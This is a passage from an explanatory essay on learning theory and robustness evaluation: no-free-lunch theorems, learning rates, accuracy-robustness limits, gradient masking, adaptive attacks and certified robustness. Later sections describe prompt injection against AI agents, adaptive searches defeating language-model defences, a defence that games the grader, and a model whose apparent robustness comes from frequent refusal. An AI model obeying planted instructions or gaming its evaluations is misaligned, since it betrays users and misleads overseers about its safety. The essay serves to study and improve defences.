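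Four equally likely inputs, a, b, c and d, are enough to show the core of the proof. The learner sees the labels of a and b. There are 16 ways to label all four inputs, and these form pairs that differ only on c. Within a pair, the learner sees the same examples and so gives the same answer for c, which is right under one labelling and wrong under the other. Averaged over all 16 labellings, the learner is therefore wrong about c half the time, and the same goes for d. Since c and d make up half of the inputs, the average error is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

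The same argument works for any other two examples, and a learner that sees the same input twice has even less information. Since the average over the 16 labellings is at least 1/4, at least one labelling gives the learner an expected error of 1/4 or more. The figures in the theorem follow from this, because if the error reached 1/8 with a probability below 1/7, its average would be less than 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4.

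With 100 times as many inputs as examples, the same calculation gives an error of at least 49.5%, which is hardly better than tossing a coin.

### A world with nothing to learn

Averaging over labellings is equivalent to choosing each label by a coin toss. Every learner then has an expected error of at least 1/4, so one distribution over labellings is hard for all learners, rather than each learner having its own hard labelling. A tester needs this kind of distribution to apply Yao's principle.

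But in the random world, the labels of a and b carry no information about the labels of c and d, so no learner can do well. For another learner to succeed where a given learner fails, we have to pick a particular labelling, and the choice depends on that learner. No single labelling defeats every learner, because for any labelling, some learner always returns it.

Labellings with a pattern are extremely rare among all possible labellings. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) considers inputs with seven yes-or-no features, which gives 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ ways to label them. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ programs are shorter than 100 bits, so at most one labelling in about 270 million has a description that short. An average over all labellings is therefore almost entirely an average over noise. A learner that prefers simple rules gains nothing on this average, but it can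 do much better than chance if the correct rule is likely to be fairly simple.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that the inductive biases of neural networks suit that structure well. This is an empirical claim that the theorem neither supports nor contradicts.

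### Wolpert's version

In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, David Wolpert (1996) compared learners only by their errors on inputs outside the training examples. He proved that for any two learners there are, loosely speaking, as many labellings that favour one as favour the other.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with someone who predicts on three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible sequences of breakfasts and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one sequence, one mistake in three sequences, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. A rule that expects the next breakfast to be like the last one therefore does no better, on average, than a rule that expects the opposite.

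This average gives every sequence the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, like several earlier critics, object that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If all sequences of 1,001 breakfasts are equally probable, then even after 1,000 good ones the next is as likely to be bad as good, so no learner can predict it better than any other.

Wolpert had anticipated the objection to equal weights. He replied that averaging over all possible weightings favours no learner either, and concluded that anyone who uses a particular learner has to show that the real world's weighting suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this average gives every weighting equal weight, which needs a justification just as much. They seem right that the equivalence claim depends on an assumption nobody has defended.

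The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. In a later essay, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert denies that the theorems advocate equal weights, which he treats as a mathematical tool. His main point is that a learner's performance depends on how well it fits the problems it meets. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a similar claim that needs no weights: for any learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well. This still allows some learners to be better than others. They cite results by the philosopher Gordon Belot about predicting endless sequences, where no learner is best because for every learner there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and in some further ones.

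Wolpert still disagrees with Sterkenburg and Grünwald about cross-validation, which chooses the learner that does best on examples held back from training. Anti-cross-validation chooses the one that does worst. The two methods do equally well when averaged over all labellings, and Wolpert points out that nobody has formalised the assumption that would justify preferring cross-validation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that cross-validation takes a list of candidate learners as input, as well as data. It only needs to do well relative to those candidates, and learning theory shows that it does.

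Held-out examples, which most fixed tests rely on, can measure a finished model's error rate without any assumption that the world has patterns, as long as the tester picks the inputs at random. If a model is wrong on half of a million equally likely inputs, the chance that it gets at least 990 of 1,000 randomly chosen inputs right is below 10⁻²⁷⁰, whatever the correct labels are. A score of 99% is therefore excellent evidence about the model's accuracy on the population that the tester sampled from.

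### Choosing the distribution before or after the sample size

The bad distribution in the textbook theorem may depend on the number of examples as well as on the learner. A learner that fails with 100 examples might do very well on the same distribution with 10,000, but the theorem provides a different distribution on which it fails with 10,000. Two definitions of learning differ on whether the distribution can change with the number of examples.

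Let H be a set of rules for labelling inputs, and let D range over the distributions that rules in H can fit with an error as close to zero as one likes. Let R(n) be a rate that falls to zero, such as 1/n or e⁻ⁿ. Then H is learnable at rate R

- uniformly, if ∃A ∃C, c > 0 ∀D ∀n 𝔼[err(A(S))] ≤ C·R(cn);
- universally, if ∃A ∀D ∃C, c > 0 ∀n 𝔼[err(A(S))] ≤ C·R(cn).

The uniform definition belongs to the classical theory of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. Its constants C and c must work for every distribution, so an adversary can wait to see n before choosing D. In universal learning, the adversary must choose D before seeing n, and the constants may depend on D. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of the universal definition because people who train models usually collect more and more data from one source.

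They give an example in which the two definitions disagree completely. The inputs come in blocks, with one input in block 1, two in block 2, and so on. Each rule in H labels some inputs from a single block "yes" and all other inputs "no".

This set is not uniformly learnable. If a learner has n examples, the adversary uses the block with 2n inputs, and the averaging proof shows that the learner's expected error is at least 1/4 for some rule. H has infinite VC dimension because there are blocks of every size.

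Yet a very simple learner succeeds universally. It answers "no" unless it has already seen the same input labeled "yes". The correct rule has only finitely many "yes" inputs, so if s of them can occur and the rarest has probability q, the expected error after n examples is at most s(1 − q)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially. The table gives this learner's expected error when all the inputs in a block are equally likely and half of them are labeled "yes".

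| Examples | Block fixed at 1,000 inputs | Block always twice as large as the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 0.3% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 0.002% | 30% |

Each row of the last column refers to a different distribution, so nobody who collects data from one source would see the error stay at 30%. But a universal guarantee can't be used to decide how much data to collect, because its constants depend on the unknown distribution. If the block has a billion inputs, the error after 10,000 examples is still almost 50%. A uniform guarantee, where one exists, gives a sufficient number of examples in advance.

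A kind of no-free-lunch theorem holds even when the adversary must use the same distribution for every sample size n. Bousquet and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, the best universal rate for a set of rules H is exponential, proportional to 1/n, or arbitrarily slow. If H contains all reasonable rules, some learner's error goes to zero on every distribution. But for any learner and any rate of convergence to zero, there is a distribution on which the learner's error exceeds that rate at infinitely many sample sizes.

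### Recent results on the two definitions

Much of the difficulty of learning can come from letting the adversary change the distribution with the sample size. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller who uses a sample of buyers' valuations to set a price. The standard impossibility results for this problem use distributions with two possible valuations, and a new distribution for each sample size. The paper shows that if any one of these distributions stays fixed as the sample grows, the seller can learn it exponentially fast. Learning can still be arbitrarily slow for other fixed distributions, where the best possible revenue is finite but no finite price achieves it.

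*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) drops the assumption that some rule in H is nearly perfect and measures how far the learner falls short of the best rule in H. In the uniform setting, the worst-case shortfall either shrinks like 1/√n or does not go to zero. In the universal setting, the shortfall can shrink exponentially, almost exponentially, somewhat faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slowly, depending on H.

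Other definitions fall in between. *Marginal-Nonuniform Multiclass Learning* (Brukhim, Hanneke and colleagues, 2026) sets out four that differ only in the order of their quantifiers. In one, the constants may depend on which inputs occur but not on the correct rule. This suits a medical centre that collects scans before deciding which disease a model should detect. With two labels, a set of rules is learnable at some fixed rate in this sense exactly when it is uniformly learnable. With many labels, some sets that are not uniformly learnable can still be learned exponentially fast in this sense.

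A learner that is good by one definition can be mediocre by the other. Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, study learners that predict numbers using a list of candidate rules. Choosing the candidate that best fits the data gives an exponential universal rate but not the best uniform rate. A method that combines the candidates' predictions achieves both when the list is finite, but they prove that a trade-off is unavoidable when the list is countably infinite.

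A learner that only fits the data can also learn slowly in the universal setting. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Hanneke and Xu, 2024) gives the example of rules that answer "yes" to every whole number from some threshold upwards. The best learner's error falls exponentially with the number of examples, n, but the error of a learner that returns an arbitrary rule consistent with the examples may fall only as 1/n.

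### One distribution for every accurate classifier

Theorems about adversarial robustness can reverse the order of a no-free-lunch theorem by fixing the distribution before considering any classifier. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes one distribution and proves a limit for every classifier on it, even one trained on unlimited data.

In this distribution, the correct label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p, and d weak features. Each weak feature is ηy, for a small η, plus random noise with standard deviation 1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is nearly useless for predicting y, but the sign of their average matches y about 99.9% of the time.

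Now let an attacker change each feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06 here. The attacker subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature, and the weak features then look exactly like those of the other class. The strong feature stays as it was, because such a small change cannot turn +1 into −1. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the limit. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

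robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p).

For p = 70%, the limit is 7δ/3, so a classifier that is right on 95% of ordinary inputs is right on less than 12% of attacked ones.

This happens because attacked inputs look like ordinary inputs from the other class. The strong feature points to the wrong class in 30% of ordinary inputs, and a classifier with an overall error rate of at most δ can misclassify at most a share δ/0.3 of these. An attacked input with a correct strong feature looks just like one of them from the other class, so the classifier gives it the other class's label in all but at most a share δ/0.3 of cases. Such inputs make up 70% of attacked inputs, which limits the classifier's accuracy under attack to 0.7 × δ/0.3 = 7δ/3. Making its permitted errors on other ordinary inputs instead would raise that accuracy by less.

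The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the classifier, since the same subtraction works against every accurate one. The attacked inputs are a fixed test that all accurate classifiers fail, and Tsipras and colleagues note that such examples will transfer between classifiers trained on separate samples. A classifier that uses only the strong feature does much better under attack, staying at 70% accuracy. So the theorem allows for robust classifiers, but the developer has to choose between robustness and accuracy.

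### Dohmatob's generalisation

Dohmatob (2019), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, extends results of this kind to a broad family of distributions. The main assumption is that each class is concentrated, which means that any group of inputs with a reasonable share of the class's probability lies close to nearly all the rest. A number σ measures the natural noise in the class. Suppose a classifier mislabels a share e of the class, where e is greater than zero, and let ε* = σ√(2 ln(1/e)). If an attacker can move inputs by a distance ε of at least ε*, then

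robust accuracy on the class ≤ exp(−(ε − ε*)²/2σ²).

For an error rate of 1%, ε* is about 3σ, and robust accuracy is at most 1% when the attacker can move inputs by twice that distance, or about 6σ. With 10,000 features and normally distributed noise, this is small compared with the distance between two inputs from the same class, which is typically about 141σ. The attacker can move an input by 6σ by changing each feature by only 0.06σ.

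Making the classifier more accurate hardly helps unless it eliminates every error. With one error in a million, ε* rises to only 5.3σ, and raising it to 10σ would require an error rate of about 2 × 10⁻²².

Each classifier has its own errors, so the attacker may need a different change for each one. Dohmatob's theorem guarantees that most inputs have a failure nearby, but it doesn't give a way to find that failure. The subtraction in Tsipras and colleagues' example, by contrast, is a complete method for producing one.

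### Whether real data fit the theorems

Concentration holds for normal distributions and for points spread evenly over a sphere. It also holds for images from a generator that turns normally distributed noise into pictures, if there is a limit on how much the generator stretches distances. But σ grows with that limit, and if σ is large, the theorem may cover only changes that anyone would notice.

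A class made up of separate clusters can violate the assumption. Suppose 1% of cat photographs show hairless cats and look very different from all the others. A classifier that mislabels exactly those photographs has a 1% error rate, yet the other 99% may be far from any error.

Accuracy and robustness don't conflict if inputs with different labels are always more than 2ε apart. An input that an attacker has moved by at most ε is then still within ε of only one class, and a classifier that assigns it to that class is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Tsipras and colleagues' distribution doesn't meet this condition, because the noise makes the classes overlap.

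People seem to show that photographs can be classified both accurately and robustly, since small changes to a picture rarely fool them. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people are less accurate than classifiers on some benchmarks, perhaps because classifiers use fragile features that people ignore. They add that classifiers may rely on such features even where a robust and accurate classifier exists. That may well be true, but then the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from how developers train classifiers, and the theorem doesn't make it unavoidable. Even if a robust classifier exists, finding it may take too much computation, as in the task that Bubeck and colleagues constructed.

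Experiments from the time found the trade-off in practice. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 classifiers of everyday photographs. On a curve fitted to the results, the size of the change an attacker needed fell by about two thirds as accuracy rose from 60% to 80%. Tsipras and colleagues found that training on attacked images lowered accuracy on unaltered images when data were plentiful, but could raise it when data were scarce. These results describe the classifiers that existed at the time, and a better training method could give different results.

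Dohmatob tested a network that read handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. As the permitted changes to the images grew, its accuracy fell slowly at first, then sharply, and finally to the level of guessing, which is the pattern the theorem predicts. Dohmatob acknowledges that confirming this would take a more extensive study. A single network is weak evidence because a fragile network could collapse in the same way even on data for which a robust network is possible.

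### Applying the theorems to one trained model

The no-free-lunch theorem for learners doesn't limit how well a particular trained model does on its actual task, because the task's correct labels don't depend on the model. Learning rates also help little, because they describe how a learner's expected error changes as it gets more data, and a trained model comes from one sample of one size.

The robustness theorems can be more informative if the tester knows enough about the data. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of ordinary inputs and 10% of attacked ones. If the data follow Tsipras and colleagues' distribution with p = 70%, no classifier with that ordinary accuracy can exceed 11.7% under attack. The developer could make the classifier much more robust only by giving up ordinary accuracy. If p is 95%, the limit is 95%, which a classifier can reach by using only the strong feature. In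 that case, the 10% score shows a serious weakness that the developer could have avoided. The tester cannot use the two scores alone to distinguish these cases, because p is a property of the data.

With Dohmatob's theorem, a tester who knows a model's ordinary error rate and a value of σ that holds for the data can infer, before attacking the model, that it has nearby failures.

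## Adaptive attacks and claims of robustness

A tester can rarely deduce a system's failures from a theorem, because nobody knows whether most real data meet the theorem's conditions. The alternative is to attack the system and see what happens. Security researchers have argued for years that a claim of robustness needs attacks designed for the system in question. The argument has four steps:

1. A robustness claim covers every input in a stated set S.
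2. A fixed test contains a small part K of S, and the people who chose K did so without regard to the defence that will face it.
3. A developer can fit a defence to K, so that it stops the attacks in K and hardly any others.
4. A system can therefore pass K whether or not the claim about S is true, so passing K does not support the claim.

A crude example proves the third step. Suppose a developer obtains FAR.AI's 1,500 prepared attacks and adds a filter that refuses any input identical to one of them. The filter stops all 1,500, but an attacker can get past it by changing a comma. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) generalise this into an informal "no-free-lunch theorem": for any attack a tester proposes, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. This also holds for attacks that were once adaptive, because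 an attack designed for one defence becomes a fixed test when someone runs it unchanged on the next.

The fourth step is a little too strong, because a developer who could have fitted a defence to K may not have done so. If the testers keep K secret and draw it at random from the attacks people currently use, passing K is good evidence of a low failure rate against those attacks. It is much weaker evidence about attacks that people will invent after studying the defence, which a robustness claim also covers. Failing K refutes the claim at once, so fixed tests can reject bad defences with little effort, and Tramèr and colleagues recommend keeping them as a sanity check.

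### Kerckhoffs's principle

An adaptive tester has to decide how much the imagined attacker knows. The standard assumption in computer security is that the attacker knows everything about the system except the secret key. It goes back to 1883, when the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy obtains a full description of it. An army can replace a stolen key in minutes, but replacing a whole cipher is slow, and designs leak through manuals, former employees and experiments.

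Nasr and colleagues adopt this principle in their study of twelve defences for language models. One of the defences, MELON, relies partly on a detail that attackers are not supposed to know. An automated search succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% of the time with full details of how it worked. Keeping the design secret would have prevented only about one in five of the successful attacks.

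It is less clear what counts as the key in an AI system. The weights are a natural candidate because a developer can keep them on its own servers, but retraining a model after a theft costs far more than changing a password. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) proposes that a credible threat model should at least let the attacker know the network's architecture and training method, and send it queries. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and assumes that the attacker knows every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials, but can observe only the system's behaviour, not its weights.

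### Gradient masking

Image classifiers provide the clearest examples of defences that seemed strong only because they were tested with unsuitable attacks. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest. An attacker who has the weights can calculate the gradient, the rate at which the scores change as each pixel changes. The usual attack changes the image slightly in the direction that most lowers the correct class's score relative to the others, recalculates the gradient and repeats, keeping the total change within the limits set by the threat model.

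Suppose a cat photograph can change in only one respect, by an amount z between 0 and 0.03. The score for "cat" is 0.60 − 4z, and the program answers "cat" if the score is at least 0.50. The slope is −4 everywhere, so the attack keeps increasing z until it reaches 0.03. The score is then 0.48, so the program gets the picture wrong.

Now the developer rounds the score to two decimal places. Its graph becomes a staircase with steps at 0.60, 0.59, and so on. The slope is zero on every step and undefined at the edges. An attack that follows the slope from z = 0 has no direction to move in, so it finds no failure. But the score at z = 0.03 is still 0.48, and the program still gets that picture wrong. Rounding has only moved the point where the errors begin from 0.025 to about 0.026.

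An attacker who notices the rounding can easily get around it in two ways. They can compare the scores at points further apart, such as 0.60 at z = 0 and 0.56 at z = 0.01, to find which direction lowers the score. They can also remove the rounding, search the smooth program and use the result against the rounded one.

Researchers call this effect gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues use very fine rounding to illustrate why an attacker who sees only scores can do better than one who follows gradients. They also found a published defence that masked its gradients in a similar way by accident. Its code took an exponential and then a logarithm, which cancel out mathematically, but the computation was so unstable that the gradients were useless. The defence's reported accuracy under attack was 57%, but it fell below 5% when Tramèr and colleagues removed those operations and used a better search.

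### The image defences of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the network, but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. The researchers designed attacks to get round the masking and, within each paper's own threat model, defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

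Researchers responded by testing their defences adaptively. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from three major conferences and got past every one, although most of the papers had already reported adaptive attacks. The table compares original and later results for some defences from both studies, measured as the share of pictures that the classifier still labelled correctly under attack.

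| Defence | First reported | Under the new attack | New attack by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |
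| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |

The threat models differ between rows, so the table does not rank the defences. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences in the later study to illustrate different ideas, so the sample was not random. But they report on every defence they selected, and the developers of twelve of the thirteen confirmed the results.

Some systems kept part of their accuracy under the new attacks. Mixup inference, which mixes each picture with others before classifying it, kept 43.9%, almost the same as the underlying model without the mixing (42.5%). The mixing therefore added almost no robustness, but the underlying model had some of its own. That model had gone through a form of adversarial training, in which the developer searches for failures during training and teaches the model to get them right. The two defences from 2018 that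 Athalye and colleagues could not fault also used adversarial training, and one of them still classified 47% of pictures correctly under attack.

Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel's brightness into a string of 0s and 1s, made adversarial training less effective. The two combined kept 30% accuracy, well below adversarial training alone, probably because the developers used a weak attack to find the training examples. Masked gradients prevented that attack from finding the model's failures, so the model never learned to correct them.

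### Language models

Much of the later work concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user, such as a web page or email. The agent may then carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's. Developers often test their defences against a standard set of these attacks.

Nasr and colleagues showed in October 2025 that these measurements can be badly misleading. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed benchmark, and their adaptive search raised it to 96%. For two defences that rely on carefully arranged prompts, the rate rose from as low as 1% to more than 95%. PIGuard, a filter that resisted attacks better than most of the defences, still let through 71%. The researchers checked the successes by hand. They warn against using the figures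 to compare defences, because they tested different defences on different benchmarks.

The later paper *SecOPD* (2026) confirms the result for Meta-SecAlign with another attack. It reports success rates of 28.9% for fixed attacks, 5.5% for a basic adaptive attack and 94.0% for an attacker trained against the defended model. An adaptive attack can therefore be weaker than fixed ones, and reporting only the 5.5% would be more misleading than reporting only the fixed test.

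Fixed tests can also rank the wrong defence first. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two training methods, ACT and BCT. On the model GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better against fixed attacks, but trained attackers then succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT. On Gemma-4-E4B, both methods cut the success rate of fixed attacks to nearly zero, but neither withstood an adaptive attacker.

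The gap between the results of fixed and adaptive attacks can reflect more than adaptation. For one small model, He and colleagues averaged the success rates of the most successful attack on each of several defences, and got 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. But they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases they had selected as vulnerable, because running everything would have cost too much. Some of the 20-point difference may come from that selection.

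Jain, Hartmann and Li's *Adaptive Adversaries* compares single-message and multi-round attacks using the same scenarios, attackers and defenders. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time when only the attacker's first message counted, and between 8.3% and 19.0% of the time over 15 rounds in which the attacker could react to earlier responses. But 15 rounds also give the attacker 15 tries. If each try had a 1% chance, at least one of 15 would succeed up to 14% of the time even without adaptation. A fairer baseline would be 15 attacks written in advance, because the difference would then show how much the attacker gained from reacting.

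The pattern also holds for privacy defences. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) studies attackers who try to work out which data was used to train a tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces for a language model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, removing the pieces that revealed the most about the data cut the attacker's score to 0.548, but an attacker who knew about the removal scored 0.694. Another defence randomises the order in which the tokenizer merges pieces. Adaptive attackers scored between 0.710 and 0.712 across its settings, so adding more randomness gave almost no extra protection.

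Successful adaptive attacks don't make the original measurements false. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tests several published defences with attacks tailored to each, and describes its results as the outcome of a harder test, not a correction of the earlier papers. A developer may still value a defence that stops 98% of known attacks if most attackers copy what they find online, but that evidence isn't enough to call the system robust.

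### What a failed attack shows

A failed attack proves only that the model resisted that attack. How much it should raise confidence in the model's robustness depends on how likely the attack was to succeed if a weakness existed.

In a subset of the scenarios that Nasr and colleagues studied, human attackers as a group succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Suppose a tester is 90% sure that a defence has an exploitable weakness, and runs a search that misses 31% of such weaknesses. If the search finds nothing, the tester's confidence should fall only to 74%, because 0.9 × 0.31 / (0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1) ≈ 0.74. If the search missed just 1% of weaknesses, the same result would lower the tester's confidence to about 8%.

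Nobody knows the miss rate for a new defence. Testers can measure it on systems they already know to be weak, but that rate may not apply to the new defence. In the staircase example, rounding the smooth program causes a search that always worked to fail every time.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a search has gone wrong:

- Attacks that take one step beat attacks that take many.
- Attackers without access to the network beat attackers who have it.
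- Even unlimited changes to the picture do not always succeed.
- Random changes find errors that the search misses.
- Allowing larger changes does not help.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in its original paper. Attacks made against another network and reused on it lowered its accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack left it at 80%. Researchers then began to take the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence did not mask gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that the signs do not cover every case, so a defence can show none of them and still seem robust because it masks gradients.

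Another common check is to run the attack longer and see whether the result still changes. Tramèr and colleagues' work on the ensemble-diversity defence, which combines several networks trained to disagree in useful ways, shows that this check also has limits. The table gives the remaining accuracy as they strengthened the attack.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original attack, 10 steps | 48% |
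| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per picture | 7% |
| A different search method on the pictures that remained | 5% |
| Several repeats of that method | 0% |

The search had converged by 250 steps, but only for that method with one attempt per picture. A tester who saw that further steps made no difference could have concluded in good faith that the defence was 10% accurate under attack.

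Testers who run several attacks can also combine the results badly. Suppose a test has two pictures, and one attack succeeds only on the first while another succeeds only on the second. Each attack leaves the classifier with 50% accuracy, so reporting only the better attack gives 50%. But a real attacker can choose a different attack for each picture, which leaves 0%. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result for each picture and then averaging. The order of quantifiers matters here too, because the robustness claim is about each picture separately.

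An attack on a language model may appear to fail because of how the responses are graded. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which a defence uses the tester's own AI grader as a filter and blocks whatever the grader would mark as harmful. This defence gets a perfect score by definition, however many harmful responses the grader misses. A model can also score well by refusing often. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) attributes much of Fable 5's apparent robustness against adaptive search to how often it declined to engage, and cautions that such a model may be no harder to break when it does engage.

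### Certified robustness

A proof can cover every input in a set without searching it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to obtain such proofs for large image classifiers. It used the defence that Lucas and colleagues later tested, which runs any classifier f on many noisy copies of a picture x and takes a majority vote. The noise for each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The vote defines a "smoothed" classifier g.

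Let pA be the probability that f gives the most frequent answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g gives the same answer for every picture whose distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) about −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

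The idea of the proof is easiest to see with two classes. Suppose f answers "cat" on 90% of the noisy copies of x, and an attacker moves the picture by a distance d. The cloud of noisy copies moves by d as well. We know nothing else about f, so we have to assume the worst f that fits the 90%. Cohen and colleagues show that this is a classifier with a straight boundary at right angles to the attacker's move, with all the "not cat" answers on the side the cloud is moving towards. The share of copies that f still calls "cat" is then

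Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − d/σ),

where Φ(v) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below v. With σ = 0.5, this is 61% at d = 0.5, exactly half at about 0.64, and 38% at 0.8. As long as it is above half, g answers "cat". Any other f that fits the 90% does at least as well, so within 0.64 no attacker can change the answer, whatever they know and however much they spend. The radius is also the largest that pA and pB alone can justify, because for any longer move some f with the same probabilities would give way.

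So certification supports a "for every" claim because it covers the worst case consistent with something the tester can measure. But nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues ran f on 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and used a cautious estimate, which left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a wrong radius. This took 110 seconds per picture on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The procedure for everyday use is much faster, but it abstains when the vote is close, and an attacker may be able to force it to abstain often.

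The certificate also covers only a small set of changes. Within the certified radius of 0.64, an attacker can change 1,000 pixel values by about 5 brightness levels out of 255. The defences of 2018 often faced attackers who could change every value by 8 levels, which in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels comes to a distance of about 12.

Each radius applies to only one picture, so Cohen and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that g labels correctly with a radius of at least r. On ImageNet it was 49% for r = 0.5, 37% for 1.0, 19% for 2.0 and 12% for 3.0. Larger radii required more noise, which makes pictures harder to recognise. Ordinary accuracy was 67% at the noise level that was best for r = 0.5 and 44% at the level that was best for r = 3.0.

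Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even robustness to small changes in pictures remained largely unsolved. Language models are harder still to certify because a jailbreak can be any text, so proving robustness to small changes is not enough, and because "harmful" has no formal definition. A developer can still prove narrower statements about the software around a model, for example that an agent has no permission to send money. For the model's own responses to arbitrary text, claims of robustness still depend on attacks having failed.

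### If every system breaks eventually

Some systems withstand adaptive tests, so these tests can reveal differences between systems, although people sometimes object that an attacker with unlimited resources can break anything. A certified classifier withstands even such an attacker inside its certified radius, and some adversarially trained classifiers have kept substantial accuracy under the best attacks anyone tried.

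The objection is much stronger when the threat model puts no limit on the input. An attacker who may change a recording as much as they like can always fool a speech recogniser, for example by drowning out the original. Tramèr and colleagues accept this, and say that success rates for unlimited attacks are not a valid basis for comparison. For a speech defence, they instead measured how large a change the attacker needed. On a scale with 65,536 levels, the median was 41 without the defence and 46 with it. The attack succeeded every time in both cases, but the defence made the required change about 12% larger.

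For language models, the corresponding quantity is usually the attacker's budget of money or effort. Let A(b) be the share of their goals that attackers achieve after using a budget b on a system. The curves for two systems can both reach 100% but differ widely at smaller budgets. The AI Security Institute's 40-fold difference in expert effort and the gap between $58 and more than $14,000 in FAR.AI's estimates are both examples. Someone who expects to gain $1,000 from a jailbreak would have reason to attack the system with the $58 estimate but not the other.

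Athalye and colleagues doubt that needing more computation to break a defence makes it more robust. If two defences are otherwise equal, and one takes a second to break while the other takes ten, they see no gain in robustness. They are right about a difference of seconds, which no attacker would care about, but the same reasoning would make encryption worthless, because encryption also relies on the computation needed to break it. Nasr and colleagues accept security that rests on computations beyond the reach of current technology, but they don't count a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day. That threshold suits their purpose of finding out whether defences work at all, but a bank or an AI company also has to consider attackers who cannot afford the cluster.

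Adaptive tests show differences between defences when they put comparable effort into attacking each one. In *SecOPD*, trained attackers succeeded 97.9% of the time against the undefended model, 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign, 61.2% against a defence trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, and 9.0% against the paper's own defence. How often attacks succeed with little effort can matter as much as how often they succeed with a lot. In the red-team study of Anthropic's models, the simplest kind of attack, a single persuasive message, succeeded in 0.42% of cases against Fable 5 and 7.63% against a later point release. A full adaptive search came within a percentage point of that rate on the newer version, so the extra effort gained attackers little there.

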